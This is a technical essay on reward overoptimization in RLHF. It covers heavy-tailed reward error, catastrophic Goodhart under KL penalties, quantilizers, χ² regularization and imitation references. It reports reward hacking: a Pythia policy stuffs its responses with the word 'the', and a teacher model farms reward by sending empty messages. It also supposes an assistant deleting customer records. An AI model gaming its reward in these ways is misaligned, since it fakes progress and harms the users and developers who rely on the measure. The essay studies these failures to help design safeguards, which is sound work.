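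An ensemble with a variance penalty follows the same principle, but only for the parts of the job where the scores are noisy. Suppose that accuracy and humour are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Every reward model adds the accuracy of a response to its score at a weight of 1. The models' weights on humour also average 1, but vary between models with variance σ². The scores for a response with humour x then have variance σ²x², and the ensemble's reward is accuracy plus x − λσ²x². The exponential formula for the best policy gives a rise in average humour of

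(1/β) · 1/(1 + 2λσ²/β).

The first factor is the incentive strength, and the second is the bonus formula with 2λ as the risk aversion and 1/β in place of the cost of effort. With β = 0.5, λ = 0.5 and σ² = 1, average accuracy rises by 2 and average humour by 0.67. With a KL penalty alone, developers would have to raise β to 1.5 to limit the gain in humour to 0.67, which would also reduce the gain in accuracy to 0.67. The ensemble weakens the incentive only for humour, which the reward models score inconsistently, while a larger β weakens it for both qualities.

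Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three combining rules come from one formula. They replace the uncertain reward r with

−β · ln E[ exp(−r/β) ],

where E is the average over the ensemble's scores. Their derivation imagines an adversary who can shift weight towards the lower scores but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from the original weights. The formula approaches the mean when β is very large and the worst case when β is close to zero. When the scores are normally distributed it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance. It is also exactly how much a worker with risk aversion 1/β would value uncertain pay.

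For response B, the formula gives −0.15 at β = 2.5, where the matching variance penalty, with a coefficient of 0.2, gives 0.8. At β = 0.5 the formula gives −3.2, while the variance penalty gives −12, far below the lowest score any member gave. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71 per cent for five normally distributed scores. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles. They use the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty to keep the formula simple, and acknowledge that the two need not match.

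A policy is not inherently risk-averse, so the caution has to come from the developers, and uncertainty alone does not justify it. Hahami and colleagues also apply ordinary Bayesian averaging to the uncertain reward, and disagreement between the scores then raises a response's value instead of lowering it. At β = 2.5, response B would be worth 5.5, more than its mean score.

A risk-neutral worker should get the full bonus however noisy the measure is, because her luck is outside her control and averages out over time. A reward model's error is instead fixed for a given response, so the policy can learn to produce answers that the model overrates. Averaging over more samples does not remove this error, so even risk-neutral designers have reason to discount scores that vary between reward models.

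The bonus formula has no term for bias. If all five reward models overrate flattery equally, σ² for flattery is zero and the formula gives the full incentive. Suppose a school based its teachers' bonuses on one examiner's marks for basic skills, with ρ and c equal to 1 and σ² equal to 4. Averaging the marks of five independent examiners would cut σ² to 0.8 and raise the best bonus from 0.2 to 0.56. But if none of the five examiners tests curiosity or essay-writing, the larger bonus would draw even more of the teachers' time away from those skills.

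## Reward errors with heavy tails

The case for a muted bonus assumes that optimizing a flawed measure weakly enough does little harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption can fail under a KL penalty. The paper defines the learned reward of a response as U = V + X, where V is its true reward and X is the reward model's error, and studies the case where X is occasionally enormous. The result is relevant to current practice because most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

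Let F̄(t) be the probability that a random quantity exceeds t. Its distribution has a heavy tail if e^(at) · F̄(t) grows without limit for every positive a, which means F̄(t) shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. Otherwise the tail is light. A standard normal quantity exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. A quantity with F̄(t) = t⁻³ exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws and exceeds 1,000 once in a billion.

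*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post that presents the theorems, gives examples of heavy-tailed quantities such as wealth, financial returns and robot sensor errors. It also mentions systems that exploit flaws in a physics simulator and earn thousands of times the normal reward.

### A large gain for almost no divergence

Suppose the learned reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy and is shifted so that its average is zero. For any constant c and threshold t larger than c, we can build a new policy that gives responses scoring above t a total probability of c/t. It multiplies the probabilities of these responses by one factor and shrinks all other probabilities by another, so that the total stays at 1.

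The new policy moves a probability of c/t − F̄(t) from below the threshold to above it. Responses above the threshold score more than t on average, and those below it score less than zero. The average learned reward therefore rises by at least

t · [c/t − F̄(t)] = c − t·F̄(t).

If the average reward is finite, t·F̄(t) shrinks to zero as t grows, so the gain is at least c in the limit.

Only two factors change the probabilities, so the KL divergence has two terms:

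(1 − c/t) · ln[ (1 − c/t) / (1 − F̄(t)) ] + (c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / F̄(t) ].

The first term goes to zero as t grows because both c/t and F̄(t) do. Since c/t is below 1, the second term is at most (c/t) · ln[1/F̄(t)]. A heavy tail means that, for any positive a, F̄(t) is larger than e^(−a·t) once t is large enough. Then ln[1/F̄(t)] is less than a·t, and the second term is less than a·c. Because a can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence goes to zero while the gain in learned reward stays at c or more.

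A normal distribution behaves differently because ln[1/F̄(t)] grows roughly as t²/2. The second term is then about ct/2, which increases with the threshold.

The table shows an example with F̄(t) = t⁻³ for t above 1 and c = 10. The gain is 15 rather than 10 because responses above a threshold t score 1.5t on average.

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference policy | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence (nats) |
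|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |

If the learned reward had a standard normal distribution, a gain of 15 would require a KL divergence of 15²/2 = 112.5 nats. With the heavy tail, the gain can even grow as t increases. If the new policy exceeds t with probability t^(−0.8) instead of c/t, the gain at t = 10¹⁰ is 150 and the KL divergence is about 0.0000005 nats.

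True reward V barely changes if it has a light tail, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small change in its average. For a standard normal V, a divergence of d nats allows a change of at most √(2d), which is 0.07 for the second row of the table. Kwa and colleagues call it *catastrophic Goodhart* when the learned reward grows without limit but true reward ends up no higher than under the reference policy. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result doesn't require the error to be independent of true reward.

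Kwa and colleagues show that the argument so far, which concerns whole responses, also holds for a language model that chooses one token at a time. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each response, so a model can reproduce any distribution over responses by choosing each token with the right probability given the text so far. The KL divergence between the two policies, added up over tokens, equals the divergence between their distributions of responses.

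### No positive bonus is weak enough

The exponential formula for the best policy requires Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, to be finite. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β because exp(r/β) grows faster than the tail shrinks. The penalized objective then has no maximum.

Suppose β is 1,000, an extremely weak incentive. If the learned reward were standard normal, the best policy would raise its average by 0.001 and the objective by 0.0005. With the tail in the table, the policy in the second row gains 15 and incurs a penalty of 1,000 × 0.0024 = 2.4. With a still larger β, a higher threshold makes the penalty negligible again. Like the homeowner in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, developers can avoid the problem only with a bonus of exactly zero, because a rare response can score so highly that even a tiny share of its score outweighs the penalty.

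Strictly speaking, a real language model cannot have a heavy-tailed reward. Its responses have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and one has the highest score. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well. An optimal policy then exists for every β, but it may not be useful. Suppose that the reward has the same t⁻³ tail but cannot exceed one million. The exponential formula gives these results:

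| β | Probability of a response scoring near the maximum |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 25,000 | about 2% |
| 20,000 | 99.7% |

Under the reference policy, fewer than one response in 10¹⁸ scores above 900,000. A large enough β now prevents most gaming, but how large it must be depends on the most extreme score, and a modest change in β takes the policy from almost no gaming to almost all gaming. A β of 50,000 would also raise the average of an ordinary quality with a standard normal distribution by only 0.00002, so an incentive weak enough to prevent gaming is too weak to teach the model anything.

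### Light-tailed, independent error

The opposite case shows how much the tail matters. Suppose that error and true reward are independent under the reference policy, so the probability of a response with true reward v and error x is p(v) · q(x). The exponential formula multiplies this by exp[(v + x)/β], and the result splits into two factors:

[ p(v) · exp(v/β) / Z₁ ] · [ q(x) · exp(x/β) / Z₂ ].

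The first factor is the distribution of true reward that the policy would have if it trained on true reward alone, so at a given β the error has no effect on it. The covariance rule for the exponential formula gives the same conclusion. When the error is independent of true reward, the covariance between true and learned reward equals the variance of true reward, so more optimization pressure always raises expected true reward.

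Part of the KL divergence still goes to raising the error. If true reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 3, both normal, the best policy raises mean true reward by 1/β and mean error by 3/β. At a divergence of 2 nats, true reward rises by 1, compared with 2 if the reward model were perfect. Independent error therefore reduces the gain in true reward at a given divergence, but never makes true reward fall.

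Kwa and colleagues conclude that true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero, provided that it has no upper bound and both tails are light. Their theorem as stated omits independence, though their discussion makes clear that it is needed. The theorem also needs tails somewhat lighter than their definition of light tails requires. For example, an error tail that shrinks like e^(−t) counts as light, but Z is infinite for β of 1 or less. Z is finite at every bonus strength when the error is normal, only below a maximum strength when it is exponential, and at no strength above zero when it is heavy-tailed.

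### Selecting high scores

These results are not specific to KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also study an optimizer that accepts any response whose learned reward reaches a threshold and treats all accepted responses equally. They assume that error and true reward are independent. If the error's tail is heavy (in a slightly stricter sense) and sufficiently heavier than that of true reward, the average true reward of accepted responses returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and true reward has no upper bound, the average grows without limit.

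In the following invented example, true reward is standard normal, and the error is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability t⁻³.

| Threshold for learned reward | Share of responses accepted | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.03 |

A modest threshold on measured reward selects good responses, but a high one selects responses with large errors. To reach a measured reward of 100, a response with a true reward of 3 needs an error of 97, while an average response, with a true reward of 0, needs an error of 100. The smaller error is only about 10 per cent more likely, so good responses have almost no advantage.

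Kwa and colleagues checked the theorems by simulating best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536. With normal error, true reward rose steadily. With log-normal error or error from a Student t-distribution (a bell curve with heavy tails), true reward rose and then fell, with the fall usually starting at an n between 100 and 1,000. With error from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite, selection never noticeably raised true reward.

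Gui and colleagues study the case between normal and heavy-tailed error, for a true reward V with an upper bound. With Laplace error, whose tails shrink exponentially at a scale b, true reward rises with n and levels off at the average of V·exp(V/b) divided by the average of exp(V/b). This is the true reward of a KL-regularized policy trained on V itself with β = b. If half of all responses are correct and b is 0.5, for instance, selection cannot raise the share of correct answers above 88 per cent, however large n is.

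The decline appears sooner when the tail is heavier. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, true reward had clearly turned down by n = 512 when the error followed a t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean a heavier tail). With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at that point, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to its starting level.

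Best-of-n sampling is also less exposed to these errors than a KL penalty, because it cannot multiply the probability of any response by more than n. The new policy with the threshold of 1,000 multiplies some probabilities by ten million, but its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats because those responses make up just one in 100 of its outputs. On the same t⁻³ tail, the best of 1,000 responses gains about 12 in learned reward, with a divergence of 5.9 nats. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for somewhat lighter tails, where the chance of exceeding t shrinks like exp(−t^θ), the learned reward of the best response grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ).

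A heavy tail in the learned reward can be harmless, because large scores may come from good responses. Yano and colleagues find that best-of-n sampling can keep improving with a heavy-tailed reward if the tail for correct answers dominates the tail for wrong ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar result when the goal and the error both have power-law tails, which shrink like a power of t. If the goal has the heavier tail, the measure remains an excellent guide to the goal however strict the selection.

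El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when this correlation falls to zero, so that more selection is useless, and a strong one when it becomes negative, so that more selection does harm. Where the error follows a power law and the goal is bounded, they suggest never keeping a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. A correlation of 0.99 then allows selection of the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. With normal error, by their formula, a correlation of 0.99 allows selection of roughly the top one in 50 billion. A high correlation on ordinary responses is therefore little help in judging how strong an incentive a measure can support unless one also knows the tail of its errors.

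### Why dependence matters

Gao and colleagues observed true reward falling while the learned reward was still rising. This cannot happen at the optimum of the penalized objective if the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the fall to dependence between error and true reward. A policy optimized toward large errors may produce features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike. They also mention the possibilities that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors or that a better search would find heavy tails in open models.

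Those alternatives could explain a return to the starting level but not a fall below it. If error is independent of true reward, a better response is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score, whatever the shape of the error's tail. Any method that only gives more weight to higher scores therefore keeps average true reward at or above its starting level. But when Ackermann and colleagues used a language model to judge mathematics answers, one policy's accuracy ended far below its starting level. Unless training also damaged the policy in ways unrelated to the reward, the judge's errors must have favoured wrong answers.

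Dependence between reward error and true quality can do harm even without heavy tails. In the invented example where harm grows with the square of gaming, the worst responses have the largest errors.

A reward model can be right on average at every level of quality and still give its highest scores mostly to mediocre responses. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is standard normal. When it lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise there is no error. The reward model is unbiased at every level, and all the tails are light. A learned reward of 6 or more comes from a mediocre response with a large error about once in 800 draws, and from an excellent response with no error about once in a billion. Almost every response that reaches this threshold is therefore mediocre, and the average true reward of these responses is about 0.4.

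Kwa and colleagues state that average true reward approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but it approaches 1. This is because responses near the top of the mediocre range need less error to pass, and when the error is normally distributed, that advantage grows with the threshold. The example still supports their argument, since average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

Gui and colleagues show that selection can also do worse than random choice. In their model, true reward lies in a bounded interval and the spread of the normally distributed error depends on it. As n grows, best-of-n sampling drives true reward towards the value with the most variable error, because a wider spread matters more than a higher average at very high scores. Selection therefore favours the worst responses if the reward model's error varies most on them. In a simulation with true rewards between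 −1.73 and 1.73, true reward had clearly turned down by n = 512 in four of the six settings of this kind. In the worst setting, it fell by 1.94 from its peak and ended below the average for random choice. In one failing case, the score still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83, which would look good on an ordinary test.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence directly. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b, their covariance is c and both are normal, the average goal among options that score above m is roughly

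m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

when m is large. If the goal varies more than the error, a + c is always positive and the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, because the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero among the top options without doing any damage. The sign can change if the error varies more than the goal. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the goal falls by 0.25 for every point gained on the measure.

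This normal model makes the goal rise or fall in a straight line, so it cannot reproduce the measured rise followed by a fall.

Lighter tails are not always safer. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal is never negative and very large errors occur mainly when the goal is close to zero. Selecting for high proxy reward then drives the goal to zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Among outcomes with proxy reward above 10, the average goal is about 0.01 if the error's probability density shrinks like x⁻³ and about 0.0001 if it shrinks like x⁻⁵.

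El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which the goal can be arbitrarily bad and the measurement error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal. The error's tail is slightly heavier where the goal is worse. As selection on the measure becomes stricter, the average value of the goal falls without limit. An employer who checked the error's mean and variance at every value of the goal would not detect the problem.

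In a less contrived example, they simulated a recommendation algorithm that adapts to users who come to like whatever they have already seen, and whose designers underestimate this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure of satisfaction had a 0.8 correlation with actual satisfaction. But the version that scored best on the measure achieved an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best available version achieved 56,539. The errors appeared to have a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that feedback between an algorithm and its users makes such tails more likely, though they do not regard one simple simulation as strong evidence.

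### Tails of real reward models

Researchers can't observe the error in a learned reward, so they look for heavy tails in the reward itself. If the learned reward has a light tail, its error very probably does too. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked approximately normal for Pythia on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and for Starling on 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a reference policy.

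They also ran an automated search for text that Starling would score unusually highly. The best text it found scored 2.24, but Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that gave this text 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in learned reward. The KL penalty would easily outweigh that gain. (The formulas printed in the paper contain sign errors. The figures here assume a log-probability of −1,339.70 for the text and an average score of −0.33 for Llama.) But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

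*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found similar evidence in a more recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. It plotted the rewards of 5,000 samples for each of two unfinished answers to a competition mathematics problem. The main body of the distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely matched that of a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues also state that common open reward models often look light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, and had to create heavy-tailed rewards artificially for their own experiments.

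Estimates of tail shape are unreliable in small samples. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of language model outputs. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier, but with 30,000 prompts the difference almost disappeared. The toxicity scores seemed heavy-tailed, although they cannot exceed 1. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the tails were light. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a model of the tail or check whether their estimates were stable at different cut-offs. Zhou did not test reward models, so this criticism applies only to their method.

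A larger difficulty is that sampling is likely to miss the rare events that matter most. Suppose that a reward model's scores look normal except that one in a million responses from the reference policy exploits a flaw and scores 1,000. A sample of 16,000 responses would miss the flaw 98 per cent of the time. A policy that exploited the flaw in 1 per cent of its responses would gain about 10 points of learned reward with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. The reassuring search result is weak evidence against exploits of this kind, because the text the search found was almost impossible under the reference policy, whereas a fluent exploit might be only unlikely.

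### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem shows that policies with huge learned rewards and almost no KL divergence exist, but it does not show that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies among many. They think training under a fixed penalty is more likely to keep increasing both learned reward and KL divergence, and true reward might grow with them.

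Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at a target, as some early work on RLHF did. If true reward has a light tail, the target limits how far it can rise, but it does not limit the learned reward. The policy can raise its score by improving its answers, gaming the reward more often, or gaming it more severely. Making an existing exploit more severe uses little extra KL, so it is the most efficient of the three. Once the score is very large, giving up some quality barely lowers it, and the policy can use the KL this saves for more gaming. Kwa and colleagues think that true reward would probably end up close to that of the reference policy, but they do not prove it.

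Kwa and colleagues tested heavy-tailed reward error on Pythia 1B, using PPO with a KL target of 0.5 nats. An existing reward model supplied the true reward, and they formed the learned reward by adding an artificial error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the responses were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model filled its responses with the word, and the learned reward passed one billion. They caution that the outcome depends on the training settings, and that limiting the size of the rewards would have prevented it.

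In that experiment, training could approach the exploit gradually because each extra "the" increased the reward. Training cannot reinforce an exploit that appears once in a billion responses until the policy happens to sample it. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* raised the related objection that training has to sample some of the extreme responses to learn them, and that developers could easily spot rewards large enough to change the policy despite being so rare. In response, the post now describes detection as difficult rather than impossible. The remaining worry is that developers may find future training methods harder to inspect, for instance if an agent learned from situations it simulates internally.

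Employers who use performance pay have the same defence. If a sales bonus suddenly pays one employee a thousand times the usual amount, an auditor will notice, however low the bonus rate. The failure the theorem describes is therefore a risk to developers mainly if nobody checks individual rewards, or if a training system acts on them before anyone can.

### Bounding the reward

The simplest remedy is to cap the reward of each response, which makes Z finite for every β. The cap also removes the incentive to make an exploit more severe once its score reaches that limit.

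A policy trained on a capped reward can still have low true reward. Under very strong optimization pressure, it gives all its probability to responses that reach the cap, so it behaves like the optimizer that accepts everything above a threshold. In the earlier example with standard normal true reward and a t⁻³ error tail, a cap of 3 gives an average true reward of 1.3 at a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats, while a cap of 100 gives 0.03 at 13.8 nats.

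Rescaling the reward, for instance by taking its logarithm, has the same limitation. It can make a heavy tail light, which gives the penalized objective a maximum. But it doesn't change how the responses are ranked, so strong enough optimization pressure still leads to the responses with the largest errors.

The cap must also apply to each response's reward, not to the policy's average reward. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a function with an upper limit to the average reward, then subtracts the KL penalty. A policy that very rarely earns an extremely high reward can bring this function close to its limit with almost no divergence, so every near-optimal policy stays close to the reference policy and does little useful work.

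Bounding the reward causes problems when the true stakes are themselves heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns have heavy tails, so an agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. But in Atari games, researchers routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1 without much harm, because the score is only a stand-in for playing well.

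If both true reward and error have heavy tails, the KL penalty restricts neither. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one of its writers says true reward could then go to any value, including minus infinity. He expects the error to have the heavier tail in practice, because reward hacking often produces very high scores and most real measures work only while people keep watching and correcting them. A commenter who expects both to have similar tails replies that almost any outcome is possible if true reward and error aren't independent.

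## What the penalty measures distance from

A cap on the reward removes the enormous scores, but the learned reward can still favour harmful conduct by an ordinary margin. The KL penalty then restrains the policy only because the reference policy rarely behaves that way. Suppose an assistant manages a company's files, and under the reference policy it deletes a customer's records in one task in a million and writes its report in rhyme just as rarely. Making either one equally common adds the same amount to the KL divergence. The exponential formula for the best policy has no term for harm, so harm affects the policy only if the reward reflects it or the reference policy already avoids it.

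### What a KL budget allows

Instead of choosing β, developers can fix a *KL budget*, an upper limit on the divergence from the reference policy. Take an event, such as deleting the records, that has probability p₀ under the reference policy and p under the trained one. Sort all responses into those that include the event and those that do not. Sorting discards detail and cannot increase the divergence, so the policy's KL divergence is at least

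p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln[ (1 − p)/(1 − p₀) ].

A policy can reach this minimum by multiplying the probability of every response that includes the event by one factor and the probability of every other response by another.

With p₀ at one in a million and p at 9.5 per cent, the first term is 0.095 × ln(95,000) = 1.09 and the second is 0.905 × ln(0.905) = −0.09, for a total of 1 nat. With p at 76 per cent, the terms are 10.29 and −0.34, for a total of about 10 nats. The table gives the highest probability each budget allows.

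| Probability under the reference policy | 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

Making the event a million times rarer under the reference policy lowers the limit on its probability at 1 nat only from 22 to 5.9 per cent. This is because each factor of ten in rarity adds 2.3 nats to the divergence of a policy that always produces the event.

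A policy reaches these worst cases only if the reward favours the event, but a small margin is enough. Under the exponential formula, a one-in-a-million event reaches a probability of one half when it scores 13.8β more than everything else. With β = 0.1 that is 1.4 points, a margin at which a reward model predicts that people will prefer the response four times in five. A reward model can make an error of this size about a rare event without having a heavy tail, and an ordinary accuracy test would not show the error.

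### Capping or charging for the ratio

Designers could instead limit how many times more probable any response may become. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent of this kind, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A quantilizer uses the learned reward to rank the actions the reference policy might take, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random with the reference policy's relative frequencies, rather than looking for the most profitable trade.

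Each action the quantilizer keeps becomes 1/q times as probable as under the reference policy, and the rest drop to zero. Expected harm is the sum, over all actions, of probability times harm, so if no action does negative harm, it can rise to at most 1/q times its value under the reference policy. With q = 0.1, the probability of a deletion can rise from one in a million to at most one in 100,000, even if the designers never thought of deletion and the learned reward strongly favours it. No other policy that raises each action's probability by at most a factor of 1/q earns a higher average learned reward, since the quantilizer gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as that limit permits.

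The KL divergence of this quantilizer is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. But many other policies lie within 2.3 nats of the reference policy, and some of them delete the records 20 per cent of the time. This is because a quantilizer caps the ratio between new and old probability, while KL divergence averages the ratio's logarithm, so a huge ratio adds little if the response remains fairly uncommon. The *χ² (chi-squared) divergence* lies between the two, since it averages the ratio itself under the trained policy and subtracts 1. The *total variation distance*, a loose alternative, is the amount of probability moved from some responses to others. For each measure, the table shows how far a policy could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event while staying within the value for the quantilizer with q = 0.1.

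| Limit | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|
| No response more than 10 times as probable | 0.001% |
| χ² divergence of 9 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of 2.3 nats | 20% |
| Total variation distance of 0.9 | 90% |

KL is far from the worst choice, since a KL limit at least rules out anything that is impossible under the reference policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a limit on total variation instead, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, however trustworthy the reference policy is.

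A quantilizer's guarantee weakens when good plans are rare. If the reference policy would produce an excellent plan only once in a billion tries, a quantilizer needs a q of about a billionth to choose it reliably, and at that setting a one-in-a-billion disaster may become certain. The designers also have to rank whole plans rather than single actions, because a system that picks each of ten successive actions from the top tenth can make a sequence ten billion times as probable as it was under the reference policy, even though each step looks ordinary.

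*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues for χ² on different grounds. It treats overoptimization as a statistical problem, where the reward model has seen too few examples of what the new policy does. If the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is e, its average error under a new policy is at most e · √(1 + χ²). With e = 0.2 and a χ² divergence of 9, the limit is 0.63. KL divergence gives no such limit. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy gained 15 points of learned reward at a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats, although the reward had a variance below 1. That policy's χ² divergence is about ten million.

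The two penalties also lead to very different optimal policies. If rewards range over R points, a KL penalty can multiply the probability of a response by up to exp(R/β), while Huang and colleagues' version, which adds the χ² divergence to the KL divergence, can multiply it by at most roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 22,000 and 11. In DPO, which fits a policy directly to human choices, their version is a one-line change that replaces the logarithm of the ratio with the logarithm plus the ratio.

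They prove that with a suitable β, the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy whose typical responses the comparison data covers, whereas DPO needs data that covers every policy it might choose. In one of their examples, no value of β makes DPO competitive, because each value either permits overoptimization or keeps the policy too close to its starting point. Adjusting the bonus would not solve the problem for an employer in that position unless he also changed what he penalizes.

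The guarantee assumes that human choices follow the true reward, apart from random variation, so the only errors come from limited data. If raters consistently favour flattery, the data covers flattering answers well and the χ² penalty offers no protection. Huang and colleagues also say it is unclear how to find the best β from data.

The χ² divergence penalizes unusual behavior more heavily than KL does, but it doesn't measure harm any better, because the heavier penalty also applies to harmless unusual behavior. The harmless switch to British spelling, which adds 6.9 nats of KL, has a χ² divergence of 1,023, over a hundred times that of the quantilizer that picks from the top tenth.

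### An imitation as the reference

These limits are only as good as the reference policy. Developers usually have in mind a person whose conduct they trust, but the reference policy is a language model trained to imitate people. Cohen and colleagues ask whether limiting KL divergence from the imitation also limits divergence from the person.

The KL penalty may not measure distance from anything, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that if A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C. Suppose a careful clerk never deletes records, and an imitation of him deletes them one time in 1,000. The clerk's KL divergence from the imitation is only 0.001 nats. A policy allowed to diverge from the imitation by 1 nat can delete records 22 per cent of the time, and its divergence from the clerk is infinite because he never deletes them.

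Training an imitation minimizes only the clerk's divergence from the imitation. It heavily penalizes a model that gives a low probability to something the clerk did, but barely penalizes one that leaves a little probability on things he never does. A good imitation should leave some there, since a finite record of his work cannot rule those things out. Reinforcement learning can then push the model toward those actions.

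Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an ideal imitator. It considers every hypothesis about the person that a computer program could express, and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. This method, Solomonoff induction, favours simple explanations and updates them on the evidence by Bayes' rule. Now let E be an event that has never happened before. The theorem states that once E happens, there is a policy that earns any chosen level of reward short of the maximum, and whose KL divergence from the imitator, measured in bits over the rest of its life, is no more than

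The total is the length of a description of E, plus the length of the reward function, plus the length of a number that fixes the target reward, plus a small constant.

The proof pairs each hypothesis with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on predicts that the person will search for the actions with the highest reward and carry them out. Describing the twin takes only a few more bits, Δ, than describing the original, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times as large. Evidence from before E doesn't change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict that evidence equally well. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), and a policy that adopts this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

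More training data hardly helps. It can only make the remaining unprecedented events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the simplest such description grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. For example, the trillionth step of an agent's life is unprecedented and very easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The agent can imitate the person perfectly, using none of its KL budget, until an unprecedented event occurs.

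How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ, which the theorem does not give for any real system. If Δ were 1,000 bits (693 nats), a limit of 10 nats over the agent's whole life would rule the policy out, but an agent allowed 10 nats per answer could reach that total by its seventieth answer. The theorem also assumes an agent that can find the reward-maximizing plan and an idealized imitator that no computer can run. Cohen and colleagues defend the imitator as a model of extremely careful, open-minded prediction, and argue that a failure in this idealized case should cause concern about systems that become more careful and open-minded.

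### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same mechanism in a real language model. Mixtral, an open model that had received no reinforcement learning, served as the reference policy and also played a student talking to a teacher. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning. Its reward for each student reply ranged from 0 to 1 and was higher the more positive a separate classifier rated the reply's mood. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. A fixed penalty per token worked badly because the reward outweighed it once the teacher found a rewarding strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent that kept the teacher from learning anything. They therefore designed the network so that it could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

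The teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and empty turns use so few tokens that many more of them fit into an episode. When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in still more turns. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, the reference policy gave a high probability to more empty messages, so each additional one added almost nothing to the KL divergence.

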